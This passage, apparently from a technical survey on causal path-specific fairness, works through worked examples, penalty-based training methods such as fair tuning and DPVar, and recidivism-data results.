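| Hired as women | 35% | 45% |
| Hired as men | 45% | 57% |

Of the 22-point gap, 10 points come from the direct effect, 10 from the indirect effect and 2 from the interaction. Suppose the designers disallow the direct effect and allow the rest. The score must then have an average direct effect of zero and an effect of 12 points through the doctorate, which is the step along the bottom row.

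If there are equal numbers of women and men, the score that meets these requirements with the smallest error is the best forecast plus 5 points for every woman and minus 5 for every man. Adding a constant to a whole group changes neither the indirect nor the spurious effect, and no other adjustment changes the group's average at so small a cost in squared error. The result is:

| | No doctorate | Doctorate |
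|---|---|---|
| Women | 15% | 65% |
| Men | 10% | 70% |

This score still uses gender. A man without a doctorate would gain 5 points if his record listed him as a woman, and a man with one would lose 5. Because half of women hold a doctorate, the two differences cancel in the average, so the score passes the audit for direct effects.

The best score that ignores gender and has the required effect gives 10% to everyone without a doctorate and 70% to everyone with one. Its mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is 37.5 squared percentage points instead of 25. Designers who disallow the direct path because they don't want gender to influence anyone's score would have to accept this larger error or require parity for individuals as well. In their experiments, Plečko and Bareinboim use a package that adjusts the data to remove the disallowed effects, rather than solving the minimisation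 problem.

Edström and colleagues avoid the cancellation even when they measure contrasts instead of slopes. They calculate each person's difference in score between the two values of the attribute, then average the absolute differences. By that measure, the direct effect in the table is 5 points. They also mention a contrast-based definition of a fair predictor, which requires parity for every contrast along each path. Their path contrasts keep X at each person's actual value on the other paths. Matching the doctorate's effect would therefore require 10 points among women and 12 among men, so a score that doesn't use gender would fail in at least one group.

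### When the average interaction is zero

The average interaction depends on how much the effect of W differs between groups and how much X shifts W. In the changed hiring model, a doctorate adds 10 more points for men than for women, and men are 20 percentage points more likely to have one, so the interaction is the product, 10 × 0.20 = 2.

For a continuous W, one has to add up such products over all values of w. If the equation for the expected outcome is smooth and there are no background features, the interaction is

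∫ [∂m(x₁, w)/∂w − ∂m(x₀, w)/∂w] · [P(W(x₀) ≤ w) − P(W(x₁) ≤ w)] dw

The first bracket is the difference between the slopes in the two groups, which must be zero everywhere for a fair predictor to exist. The second is the net share of people whose W moves past the value w when X changes from x₀ to x₁. In the example Y = X + W + X·W, the slopes differ by 1 everywhere, and the second bracket integrates to 1, the average shift in W.

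The formula shows how much weaker the condition on averages is. The integral is zero if the slopes are equal everywhere, but also if X doesn't affect W or if positive and negative contributions cancel.

Plečko's structural criterion covers the first two possibilities. It says that direct and indirect effects don't interact if either of two things is true. One is that the equation for the outcome is additive in X and W:

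f_Y(X, Z, W, U_Y) = f₁(X, Z, U_Y) + f₂(Z, W, U_Y)

The other is that X doesn't appear in the equation for W. He proves that the average direct-indirect interaction is zero whenever the criterion holds. A nonzero average therefore shows that the effects interact, but they may still interact when the average is zero.

The additive form looks almost the same as the split g(w, z) + h(x, z) in the theorem on fair predictors. The difference is that Plečko applies it to each person's outcome, including the noise, while a fair predictor requires it only of the expected outcome. Take

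Y = X + W + X·W·U_Y

where U_Y is independent noise with an average of zero. The equation isn't additive, but the expected outcome is x + w, so the score W is a fair predictor. For yes-or-no outcomes, Plečko replaces the equation with the probability of a yes, and the additive forms coincide.

### An attribute that doesn't affect the allowed variable

If X doesn't influence W, the conflict remains for slopes but disappears for averages. For example, the model where X and W are independent coin flips and Y = X + W + X·W has no fair predictor for slopes. But changing X doesn't change W, so the average effect of X through W is zero whatever the value of X on the direct path. Any score that ignores X matches that zero effect.

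The average requirement puts no limit on how a score uses W, because it concerns the influence of X, and none of that influence passes through W. It therefore allows W and 2W, but also a constant and even −5W, which falls when the outcome rises. Allowing all of these is defensible if the designers care only about differences caused by X. The pointwise requirement also preserves the effect of W, which matters to a person who has earned a higher W and expects the score to reflect it.

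The interaction is still present in the outcome, but not in the indirect part of the gap. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which shows where the interaction appears. It splits the direct effect into a controlled direct effect, with W fixed at a chosen reference value for everybody, and a reference interaction, which is the change in that effect when W instead takes the value it would have under x₀. The other two parts are the indirect effect measured from the x₀ baseline and a mediated interaction, which equals Plečko's direct-indirect term.

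With the coin flips and a reference value of W = 0, the controlled direct effect is 1. X adds one more unit for the half of people with W = 1, so the reference interaction is 0.5. The direct effect is the sum of the two, 1.5, and the indirect effect and the mediated interaction are both zero. If the reference value is W = 1 instead, the controlled direct effect is 2 and the reference interaction is −0.5, but their sum is still 1.5.

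### Interactions that cancel

Opposite interactions can also cancel when X does affect W. In one of Plečko's examples, the outcome is

Y = (2Z − 1)·X·W

where X and Z are independent coin flips. Among people with X = 1, W raises the outcome by 1 if Z is 1 and lowers it by 1 if Z is 0. Among people with X = 0, W has no effect. He sets W = 1 − X, but then X·W is always zero, and the outcome in the data never varies. Suppose instead that W is 1 for 80% of people with X = 0 and 20% of people with X = 1.

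If X is held at 1 on the direct path, changing X from 0 to 1 along the path through W lowers the outcome by 0.6 on average for people with Z = 1 and raises it by 0.6 on average for people with Z = 0. If X is held at 0 on the direct path, the same change affects no one. The average effect through W over the whole population is therefore zero in both cases, and so is the average interaction. A constant score satisfies every requirement on the averages, even though W affects the outcome for everyone with X = 1.

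Calculating the interaction separately for each value of Z, as Plečko recommends, brings the conflict back. Among people with Z = 1, a score that ignores X would need an effect through W of −0.6 to match one value and 0 to match the other. But even among people with the same Z, the calculation averages over W, so interactions at different values of W can still cancel.

He also defines interactions for people who share the same values of X, Z and W, and even for single individuals. Estimating these from observational data requires much stronger assumptions, because they depend on what would have happened to the same person under several values of X. The pointwise condition of Edström and colleagues doesn't depend on this, because it compares the expected outcomes of different people.

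## What if the disallowed path runs through another variable?

Designers can block a disallowed path that runs through a mediator at the mediator instead of at the outcome. They replace the recorded mediator with a generated one that the protected attribute does not influence, then predict the outcome from the generated one. This can work even when an interaction in the outcome's equation makes it impossible to block the path at the outcome, but the generated mediator usually loses information about individuals.

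Suppose a court decides that biased policing has inflated the number of prior offences for one racial group, and so disallows the path from race through prior offences to risk. Leaving prior offences out of the score would block that path. But unemployment may also lead to offences, and the score's designers may want to keep its influence. They would then need a count of prior offences that still reflects unemployment but not race.

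### Where to block the path

In an appendix, Edström and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases. Their Proposition 3 considers one disallowed path from X to Y and one allowed path ending in Y. It states that a fair predictor exists if some variable V on the disallowed path, other than X itself, meets either of two conditions:

- V is not on the allowed path.
- The expected value of V, given its direct causes, contains no interaction between the cause through which the disallowed path reaches V and the cause through which the allowed path reaches it.

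The designers generate a substitute V̂ that does not respond to the disallowed cause, then use V̂ to generate the downstream variables one at a time. The condition on interactions is the same as in the main theorem, with V in place of Y. If the disallowed path is the direct link X → Y, the only candidate for V is Y, so the proposition adds nothing to the theorem.

The appendix only outlines a proof, and the outline silently assumes that the two paths reach V through different causes. Without that assumption the proposition is false. Take

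W = X·Z + U_W

Y = W + U_Y

with X → W → Y disallowed and Z → W → Y allowed. Both paths reach Y through W. Read literally, the condition at Y requires the second derivative of the expected outcome with respect to w to be zero, which it is. Yet no predictor built from these variables' direct causes is fair. Predictive parity requires the score to have slope 1 in Ŵ, so Ŵ must not respond to X, but it also requires Ŵ to have slope x in Z.

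The choice of V also matters when paths share their first link and then divide. Suppose X influences M, and M influences Y both directly and through L. If only X → M → Y is disallowed, blocking it at M would also block the allowed path, X → M → L → Y. The designers have to block it at Y, which works if M and L do not interact there. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* calls M a "recanting witness" because the effect along one branch depends on the values that M would take for the same person under two values of X. Nobody can learn from data how those values go together, so calculating the effect requires further assumptions.

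Designers can still remove an effect they cannot measure. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) does so by deleting the arrow into the decision on each disallowed path. This also removes any allowed path that uses the same arrow.

### An interaction at the outcome but not at the mediator

Edström and colleagues illustrate their proposition with the model

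W = b₁X + b₂Z + U_W

Y = b₃X + b₄·W·Z + U_Y

where X and Z share an unobserved cause, as in the small model. The paths X → Y and X → W → Y are disallowed, and Z → Y and Z → W → Y are allowed.

Blocking X → W → Y at the outcome fails. The score would have to ignore W, but its slope in Z would have to be b₄w. The mixed second derivative of the expected outcome in w and z is b₄, not zero. The expected value of W, in contrast, is b₁x + b₂z, which contains no interaction. The designers can therefore generate W without X and use the result to predict Y:

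Ŵ = b₂Z

Ŷ = b₄·Ŵ·Z

They also drop b₃X, which they can do because X does not interact with anything in the outcome's equation.

| Link | Slope in the real equations | Slope in the generated equations |
|---|---|---|
| X → W | b₁ | 0 |
| X → Y | b₃ | 0 |
| Z → W | b₂ | b₂ |
| W → Y | b₄z | b₄z |
| Z → Y | b₄w | b₄ŵ |

The appendix gives the slope for Z → Y as a separate coefficient of Z, but the model has no such coefficient. The correct slope is b₄w, the derivative of b₄·w·z with respect to z. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because predictive parity compares the two equations at equal values of their inputs, and b₄ŵ equals b₄w when ŵ = w.

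For an actual person, however, Ŵ and W usually differ. If all four coefficients are 1, somebody with X = 2, Z = 1 and U_W = 0 has W = 3 but Ŵ = 1. Although the equations match, one more unit of Z raises this person's expected outcome by 3 when W is fixed, but raises their score by only 1 when Ŵ is fixed.

As a result, whether a fair predictor exists can depend on how much detail the analyst puts in the causal diagram. Leave W out of the diagram, and the expected outcome becomes

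E[Y | X = x, Z = z] = x + xz + z²

Now X interacts with Z, so by the main theorem no fair predictor exists. Adding W to the diagram makes one possible, although the people and their outcomes are the same. Proposition 3 therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the main theorem, which requires the score to match the real slope at each person's own recorded features.

### What the generated mediator loses

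Ŵ leaves out U_W, the part of W that comes from neither X nor Z. If W is the number of prior offences and Z is months of unemployment, everyone with the same months of unemployment gets the same generated count, whether their actual count is zero or twenty. X has no influence on U_W, so removing the effect of X did not require discarding U_W.

The method also needs a variable to generate Ŵ from, as Edström and colleagues acknowledge. If Z did not influence W, Ŵ would be a constant k and the score would be b₄·k·Z. Its slope in Z would be the same for everyone, although the real slope varies with W. If k were 0, the average of W, everyone would get the same score. Even that score would formally satisfy predictive parity, because its equation still has the right slope at every value Ŵ might have taken.

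The designers have to fit W with X included and then delete the X term, as with the outcome in the linear model. With all coefficients equal to 1, a regression of W on Z alone would give 1.5Z instead of Z. Edström and colleagues propose tuning one network to predict W with no slope in X, tuning another to predict Y with W → Y marked as allowed, and feeding the first network's output into the second. They recommend this when the condition probably fails at the outcome but holds at an earlier variable. They also suggest it when a mediator predicts the outcome well but isn't a business necessity.

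### Zero influence without a missing arrow

Edström and colleagues remark that if a predictor has statistical parity along a path, at least one arrow on that path must be missing from the predictor's diagram. This holds for a direct link, which has only one slope. On longer paths, the product of the slopes can be zero everywhere even though no single slope is. Let S be 1 in districts with biased policing and 0 elsewhere, and let

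W = S·X + U_W

Ŷ = (1 − S)·W

The slope of W in X is S, and the slope of the score in W is 1 − S. Their product is zero in every district, because X affects people's records only in districts where the score doesn't depend on them. Both arrows are still in the graph, since each effect is present in some districts.

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, uses a similar construction, in which a treatment changes the mediator for some people and the mediator changes the outcome only for others. In his example with a single person, the treatment moves a three-valued mediator between 1 and 2, but the outcome differs only when the mediator is 3. He quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who expected such a complete lack of overlap only in "extremely unusual settings". But a designer can create such a setting deliberately, and the score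 above would be a sensible way to use police records that are reliable only in some districts.

The same example shows that Proposition 3's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let the real outcome be (1 − S)·W + U_Y, with X → W → Y disallowed and S → W → Y allowed. X and S interact at W, and both paths reach Y through W, so no variable meets the condition. Yet the best forecast, (1 − S)·W, is already a fair predictor.

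If the score also uses X directly, a zero product doesn't even guarantee a zero path-specific effect. Take

W = max(0, X)² + U_W

Ŷ = max(0, −X)²·W

X changes W only when X is positive, and W changes the score only when X is negative, so the product of slopes is zero at every value of X. But a path-specific effect can use a different value of X on each path. If X is held at −1 on the direct path and changed from 0 to 1 on the path through W, both W and the score rise by 1. The slope condition does not detect this effect because it evaluates both slopes at the same X. Designers can rule out the effect by requiring the same slope to be zero everywhere, which amounts to a missing arrow in the causal graph.

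### Correcting the mediator instead of replacing it

To keep the information in U_W, one can remove only the influence of X from each person's recorded W. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam infer the noise and recompute the mediators as in the test for counterfactual fairness, but set the protected attribute to a baseline value only on the disallowed links. In the model above, with all coefficients equal to 1 and a baseline of X = 0, the corrected mediator is

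W − X = Z + U_W

The person with W = 3 and X = 2 gets a corrected value of 1, and someone with the same X and Z but W = 5 gets 3. Ŵ would be 1 for both. The table compares the resulting scores, each with the best constant added.

| Value used for W | Score, up to a constant | Mean squared error beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (same score for everyone) | 0 | 25 |
| Generated, Ŵ = Z | Z² | 9 |
| Corrected, W − X | Z² + Z·U_W | 7 |

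The corrected score requires each person's X at prediction time, while the score based on Ŵ requires it only for training. An organisation that is not allowed to use the protected attribute in individual decisions may have to accept the larger error.

Chiappa and Gillam make the same complaint about the earlier method of Nabi and Shpitser, which averages over every mediator on a disallowed path and so loses information specific to the individual. When the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status were disallowed on the Adult income data, that method predicted 72% of incomes correctly, compared with 82% without constraints. Chiappa and Gillam's correction reached 79% after 15,000 training steps, though some of the difference may come from their more flexible model. Its accuracy fell to 74% after 20,000 steps, no better than a dummy classifier.

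Correcting the mediator requires the right equation for it. If the true equation for W contains a term X·Z and the analyst fits a model without it, the term ends up in the inferred noise, and the "corrected" mediator still depends on X. To address this, Chiappa and Gillam add a latent variable to the model and penalise differences in its inferred distribution between groups.

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) uses ranks instead of an equation with additive noise. Its procedure adjusts the variables that the protected attribute influences, in causal order, except the accepted mediators. For example, it gives a woman with more education than 60% of women the level that exceeds 60% of men. Her salary then moves to the same rank among men with her new level of education. *fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) presents software for this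 procedure.

No data can test the assumption that people would keep their ranks, as with Silva's two groups. But Plečko and Meinshausen prove that part of the guarantee holds even if this assumption is wrong. If the protected attribute shares no causes with the other variables, changing it while holding the accepted mediators fixed leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, though individuals' scores might still change.

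A yes-or-no mediator doesn't give people unique ranks, so the procedure breaks ties at random. In the hiring model, 50% of women and 70% of men hold a doctorate. Adapting women's records to the male baseline would leave existing doctorates unchanged and give each woman without one a 40% chance of being credited with one. This raises the share of women with a doctorate to 70%, but two women with identical records can receive different scores.

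Correcting the mediators does not guarantee predictive parity along the allowed paths. In an example by Plečko and Meinshausen, a regression on the corrected data gives a nonzero coefficient to an accepted mediator that has no effect on the outcome. Like the postcode in the loan example, the mediator acts as a proxy for the protected attribute, whose influence remains in the training outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen solve this by adapting the outcome as well. Their formal requirement only limits the size of the gap between groups, so it is weaker than requiring each allowed effect to match.

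Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, also move mediators one at a time from one group's distribution to the other's, but without using random draws for categorical ones. They interpret the result causally only if the attribute is as good as randomly assigned, perhaps after accounting for other recorded features, and if no hidden factors distort the effects of the mediators. Otherwise, they treat it as a description of how the groups differ. For race, a "corrected" record therefore may not be the one the person would have had.

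One can also remove a link while generating artificial data. *DECAF* (2021) trains a separate network for each variable, using only that variable's direct causes as inputs. To cut X → W, it feeds the network for W a random value of X, drawn independently of the rest of the record. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) points out that this requires no refitting, so the other inputs cannot become proxies for X at that step. Unlike Ŵ, the generated W keeps realistic random variation, but the records describe invented people. A predictor trained on them still needs a value of W for each real applicant, and the recorded value is influenced by X.

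## What happens when a model is trained with both penalties?

If a predictor exists that satisfies both kinds of parity, raising the weights on the two penalties brings both penalties towards zero. If none exists, beyond some point one penalty can be lowered only by raising the other.

Training minimises the prediction error plus each penalty times its weight. Both penalties are zero for a fair predictor, so its total is just its prediction error. The best model's total can't be higher than that, so neither of its penalties can exceed the fair predictor's error divided by that penalty's weight. In the small model with the linear outcome, the fair predictor Z + W has an error of 2 beyond the unavoidable noise. At a weight of 100, each penalty is therefore at most 0.02.

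No score avoids both penalties when the outcome is X·Z·W. For scores of the form t·X·Z·W, with t between 0 and 1, the absolute slope in X averages 1.69t, and the slopes in W and Z miss their targets by an average of 3.55(1 − t) in total. Lowering t reduces the disallowed influence of X but distorts the allowed influence of W and Z by about twice as much. It therefore reduces the combined penalty only if the weight on the slope in X is more than 2.1 times the weight on the mismatches in W and Z.

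### The fair-tuning loss

Edström and colleagues call their method fair tuning. Write f̂ for a forecast fitted without penalties and f for the score being tuned. For the small model, the loss is the average over people of

(f − f̂)² + λ_S·|∂f/∂x| + λ_P·(|∂f/∂w − ∂f̂/∂w| + |∂f/∂z − ∂f̂/∂z|)

The squared term keeps the score close to the forecast. The term with λ_S penalises any direct influence of X, and the term with λ_P penalises slopes in W and Z that differ from the forecast's. The algorithm has four steps:

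1. Fit a neural network that predicts the outcome from all its direct causes, including X.
2. Copy its parameters into a second network.
3. Build the loss from a causal diagram that marks each path as allowed or disallowed.
4. Train the second network on this loss, keeping the first one fixed as the reference.

When tuning starts, the copy and the first network are identical, so only the λ_S term is above zero. The squared term compares the copy's outputs with the first network's instead of with the recorded outcomes, so that the copy doesn't fit the noise in those outcomes. The designers can then use all their data for tuning. But any error in the first network's slopes carries over to the copy, because those slopes are the targets for predictive parity.

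The method needs a causal diagram but not the equations behind it. It also needs a smooth activation function, because the loss contains slopes that training must differentiate again. Each pass of tuning takes longer than a pass of ordinary training, but the time for both grows linearly with the number of people, features and neurons.

Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues had already penalised slopes in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021), where they train a network so that its slopes match what an expert knows about an effect. The expert might know that running more lowers body mass index, or that a drug's effect is U-shaped in the dose. Fairness is the special case in which the required effect is zero. An expert who knew the true effects of W and Z could impose those as well, but few designers of a risk score know how much each prior offence should add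 to the score. Fair tuning instead takes these slopes from the data.

### How heavy the weights must be

For the linear outcome, one can calculate the exact minimum of the loss, assuming that the first network has learned −X + Z + W perfectly. With both weights equal to λ, the best score is

−(1 − λ/4)·X + Z + W

for λ up to 4, and Z + W for any larger λ. The slope in X shrinks steadily to zero while the slopes in Z and W stay at 1. The score reaches zero influence at a finite weight because the penalty uses absolute values, which push just as hard on a small slope as on a large one.

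Without the λ_P term, a weight of only 1.2 is enough to remove the slope in X, because Z and W can act as proxies for X. The score is then 0.8Z + 0.4W, which is the same score that refitting without X gives.

### The simulations

Edström and colleagues tested fair tuning on simulated data from the small model, with both the linear and the product outcome. They set the noise variance σ² to 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 and ran 500 replicates at each level, each with 1,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. They compared fair tuning, with λ_S = λ_P, with three alternatives:

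- the unconstrained network
- tuning for statistical parity only, with λ_P = 0, which they base on the method of Kancheti and colleagues
- the unconstrained network with X replaced by its mean

On the test data, they measured the prediction error, the size of the slope in X, and how far the slopes in W and Z were from the true slopes.

With the linear outcome, heavier penalty weights improved fair tuning on both parity measures, as the theorem predicts. Replacing X with its mean also did very well on both. Tuning for statistical parity alone gave more accurate predictions than fair tuning, but it turned W and Z into proxies for X and lowered their slopes.

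With the product outcome, heavier weights reduced the slope in X but did not bring the allowed slopes closer to the truth. Fair tuning now predicted better than tuning for statistical parity only, partly because it kept some of the direct influence of X, which the designers had disallowed. Replacing X with its mean predicted poorly and reproduced the allowed slopes worst of the fairness methods.

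Edström and colleagues say heavy parity-only tuning led to poor predictions because the constraint is strong. If the errors were large, the constraint can't be the whole explanation, because the most accurate score that ignores X has an error of 4.8 beyond noise, compared with 54 for a constant score. Heavy weights may have made the network hard to train. The weights were 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times the noise variance, so at σ² = 25 the heaviest weight was 2,500.

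At σ² = 0, this scaling makes every weight zero. The tuned network starts as a copy of the unconstrained one, and its loss is already zero, so tuning changes nothing. The main comparison therefore tests the penalties at only five of the six noise levels.

Edström and colleagues scale the penalty weights by σ² because the best possible prediction error equals the noise variance. That is true of the error against recorded outcomes, but the tuning loss measures distance from the first network, and that distance doesn't grow in proportion to σ². Multiplying the weights by σ² therefore makes the penalties stronger relative to the rest of the loss as the noise increases. In the exact calculation for the linear outcome, a weight of σ² leaves a slope of −0.75 in X when σ² is 1 but removes the slope completely when σ² is 4 or more. Any improvement from heavier weights at those noise levels must be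 due to the limits of the data or the training.

### Two Pareto fronts

In a separate experiment at zero noise, Edström and colleagues tuned networks with 1,024 pairs of penalty weights, with λ_S and λ_P each ranging from 0 to 100, and plotted the two parity losses against each other. A result is on the Pareto front if no other pair of weights lowered one loss without raising the other.

For the linear outcome, the front passes close to the point where both losses are zero. It doesn't reach that point because the first network estimates the true slopes with some error, and tuning preserves that error. For the product outcome, the front stays well away from that point.

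For the product outcome, the theorem shows that no function could reach zero on both measures, so the front's distance from zero is not just a result of poor training. On real data, nobody knows the true slopes, so a front that stays away from zero might reflect a real interaction, an inflexible network or too little training. Edström and colleagues also plotted a front for the COMPAS data, on which equal weights of 10 gave a good compromise.

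### Penalties on average effects

Plečko and Bareinboim also put their averaged requirements into a training loss in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. They add up the squared differences between each effect on the score and its target. The target is zero for a disallowed effect, and for an allowed effect it is the corresponding effect on the outcome. They use one weight for all the differences, which is enough because some score always meets all the averaged requirements, so the designers don't have to choose which one to sacrifice.

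The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the violation, so any finite weight generally leaves a small violation. Plečko and Bareinboim use binary search to look for the smallest weight at which a statistical test detects no violation. They fit a network at the midpoint of a range of weights, then test on separate data whether each effect differs significantly from its target. If any does, they continue with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. With a small evaluation sample, the test has little power, so the search can settle on a weight that leaves a sizeable effect.

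### Penalising the gap between groups

A designer might penalise differences in average scores instead of influence along a path. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, do this with a penalty they call DPVar:

DPVar = Var(E[Ŷ | X])

The population parity penalty is the variance of the average score across values of the protected attribute, and it is zero exactly when the mean version of population parity holds. The predictor doesn't take the protected attribute as an input.

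The average score at each value of X changes whenever the predictor does, so Petrulionyte and colleagues train a second network to predict the current scores from X, and update the two networks in turn. If people with a certain value of X score above average as a group, the penalty pushes their scores down through any of the predictor's inputs.

DPVar, the same measure of inequality in means that Tierny and colleagues use, is 4.5 for the fair predictor Z + W, while both path penalties are zero. Replacing the penalty on the direct path with DPVar therefore brings back the conflict, even though the outcome is linear and contains no interaction.

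The smallest total change to the two slopes of Z + W that makes DPVar zero is to lower the slope in W from 1 to −0.5, which gives the earlier score Z − W/2. If W were the number of prior offences, each additional offence would lower the predicted risk.

Something similar happens if one minimises only the prediction error plus DPVar, with no penalty on mismatched slopes:

| Weight on DPVar | Slope in W | Slope in Z | DPVar | Error beyond noise |
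|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Very large | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0 | 2.43 |

At a weight of 2, the score does not depend on W, and at any larger weight it falls as W rises. A constant score has an error of 3, so full mean parity removes most of the score's predictive value.

If X were an input, the score Z + W − 1.5X would avoid this conflict, but only by bringing back a disallowed direct effect.

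None of this is a flaw in DPVar as a measure of average differences, and Petrulionyte and colleagues make no causal claim for it. In one of their simulations, the average of one feature varies with the protected attribute, but for a second feature only the spread varies. One version of their method came close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range and kept using the second feature, which is allowed under mean parity.

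Other penalties are designed to enforce full independence. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. It also penalises joint dependence on several attributes, because a model can treat women and men equally, and each ethnic group equally, but still disadvantage women of one ethnic group. For linear scores in the small model, full independence and equal averages are equivalent, so this penalty leads to the same conflict as DPVar.

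### A formula for one averaged constraint

If the only requirement is that one averaged path effect be zero, no penalty weight is needed. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* gives a formula for the score with the smallest squared error, for a protected attribute with two values:

f*(v) = m(v) − Θ · D(v) / E[D(V)²]

Here v stands for all of a person's features, including the protected attribute, and m is the best unconstrained forecast. Θ is the average effect of the attribute on that forecast along the disallowed paths. D(v) measures how strongly a change in the scores of people with features v would alter Θ. Dividing by the average of D² makes the total correction just large enough to bring Θ to zero.

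The formula is simple because the averaged effect of any score f equals E[f(V)·D(V)]. To make this effect zero with the smallest increase in mean squared error, we subtract from m its projection onto D, as in a regression. People whose scores have the most weight in the effect get the largest corrections. The correction adds Θ²/E[D²] to the mean squared error, so doubling the disallowed effect quadruples the added error.

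In the original hiring model, for example, a doctorate is worth 50 points to everyone. If there are equal numbers of women and men and only the direct effect of gender is disallowed, Θ is 5 points. For a woman, D is −1 divided by women's share of the applicants, or −2. For a man, D is 2 times the share of women with his doctorate status, divided by the share of men with that status.

| | Best forecast | D | Corrected score |
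|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no doctorate | 10% | −2 | 12.3% |
| Woman, doctorate | 60% | −2 | 62.3% |
| Man, no doctorate | 15% | 3.33 | 11.2% |
| Man, doctorate | 65% | 1.43 | 63.4% |

Men without a doctorate get the largest correction because they make up only 30% of men, but the direct effect is averaged using the share of women without a doctorate, which is 50%. Changing these men's scores therefore changes the direct effect a lot while adding little squared error.

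The corrected score has an average direct effect of zero, but it still uses gender. Men score 1.1 points lower than women among people without a doctorate, and 1.1 points higher among people with one. A doctorate now adds 52.2 points to a man's score, although in real hiring it adds 50.

The formula places no condition on allowed effects, so it doesn't prevent this distortion. A fair predictor exists in this model, but the formula doesn't return it. If one also requires the indirect and spurious effects to match those on the outcome, the most accurate score is 12.5% without a doctorate and 62.5% with one, for both women and men. This predictor is fair, and keeping the allowed effect intact raises the error here only from 5.7 to 6.25 squared percentage points.

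*Fair Risk Minimization* contains an example where the cancellation is larger. A background feature is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people with higher values are more likely to belong to group 1. Belonging to group 1 adds 0.75 to a person's expected outcome, and the designers disallow this effect. *Fair Risk Minimization* rejects scoring everyone as a member of group 0 because this gives larger errors and lowers the average score. Replacing the group value of 0 with a better constant would correct the average.

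The optimal score is instead about 0.22 higher for members of group 1 than for otherwise identical members of group 0 when the feature is 0, and about 0.52 lower when it is −2 or 2. These differences average to zero, so the score satisfies the constraint. Scoring everyone as a member of group 0 removes the effect of group membership for each person and preserves the effect of the background feature.

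## What do studies on real data show, and what does compliance cost?

On the Broward County recidivism data, a score can avoid nearly all direct influence of race, sex and age and still use prior offences and the charge much as an unconstrained model does, with a loss of about three percentage points of accuracy. Both the loss of accuracy and the remaining gap between racial groups depend on which paths the designers disallow.

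### The same data with different disallowed paths

Two studies of these data differ widely in which effects they disallow. Edström and colleagues protect race, sex and age. They disallow the direct effect of each but allow every path through prior offences and the degree of the charge, and they want a score to keep the effect of prior offences. Plečko and Bareinboim protect only race. The court they imagine disallows both the direct effect of race and its influence through the criminal record, including prior offences, but accepts differences that come from age and sex.

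Edström and colleagues kept only African-American and Caucasian people, who made up about 60% and 40% of the resulting sample. Since 47% of the sample reoffended within two years, a rule predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right 53% of the time. The table gives averages over 1,000 random resamples of the data.

| Model | Accuracy | Ranking | Disallowed influence | Mismatch on allowed links |
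|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Both penalties, equal weights of 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both penalties, weights of 10 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Statistical parity only, weight of 10 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes held at fixed values | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Ranking is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender. The last two columns show the two fairness losses, computed from slopes on the log-odds scale.

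With equal weights, tuning removes nine tenths of the disallowed influence and barely changes the allowed slopes. Dropping the penalty on mismatched slopes removes the rest of the disallowed influence but raises the mismatch to 0.38. Accuracy doesn't improve in return, although it did in the simulations with the linear outcome. The three tuned scores rank people equally well, and the intervals around their accuracies overlap.

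Holding the attributes at fixed values gives almost the same ranking but a lower F1 score, 0.51 compared with 0.58 to 0.60 for the tuned scores. F1 combines the share of predicted reoffenders who do reoffend with the share of actual reoffenders that the model identifies. It is probably lower here because this model treats everyone as having the most common race and sex, which can shift all the scores relative to the 50% threshold.

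The unconstrained network has a mismatch of zero because mismatch is measured against it. A small mismatch therefore means that a score is close to that network, not necessarily to the true slopes.

Slopes are also a doubtful measure for race and sex, which have only two values here. The penalty acts on the slopes at 0 and 1, but the score can still change between them. The function 3x² − 2x³, for example, is flat at both points and rises by 1 from one to the other. Edström and colleagues therefore also computed contrasts, the average absolute change in log-odds when a person's attribute switches. For the score with equal weights, the two measures diverge:

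| Loss | From slopes | From contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of race | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Influence of sex | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Mismatch for degree of charge | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At a predicted risk of 50%, a change of 0.11 in the log-odds moves the risk by almost 3 percentage points. Neither race nor sex has a measurable influence on the other two tuned scores by either measure. Edström and colleagues advise designers who want parity in contrasts to include the contrasts in the training loss.

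### What the commercial score adds to the gap

Plečko and Bareinboim split the gap between white and non-white people into direct, indirect and spurious effects for actual reoffending, for the predictions of Northpointe (the company that developed COMPAS), and for their own adjusted predictions, which they designed to comply with the court's ruling. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means that the effect raises the average for non-white people.

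| Effect | Reoffending | Northpointe | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6.00 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Sum | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

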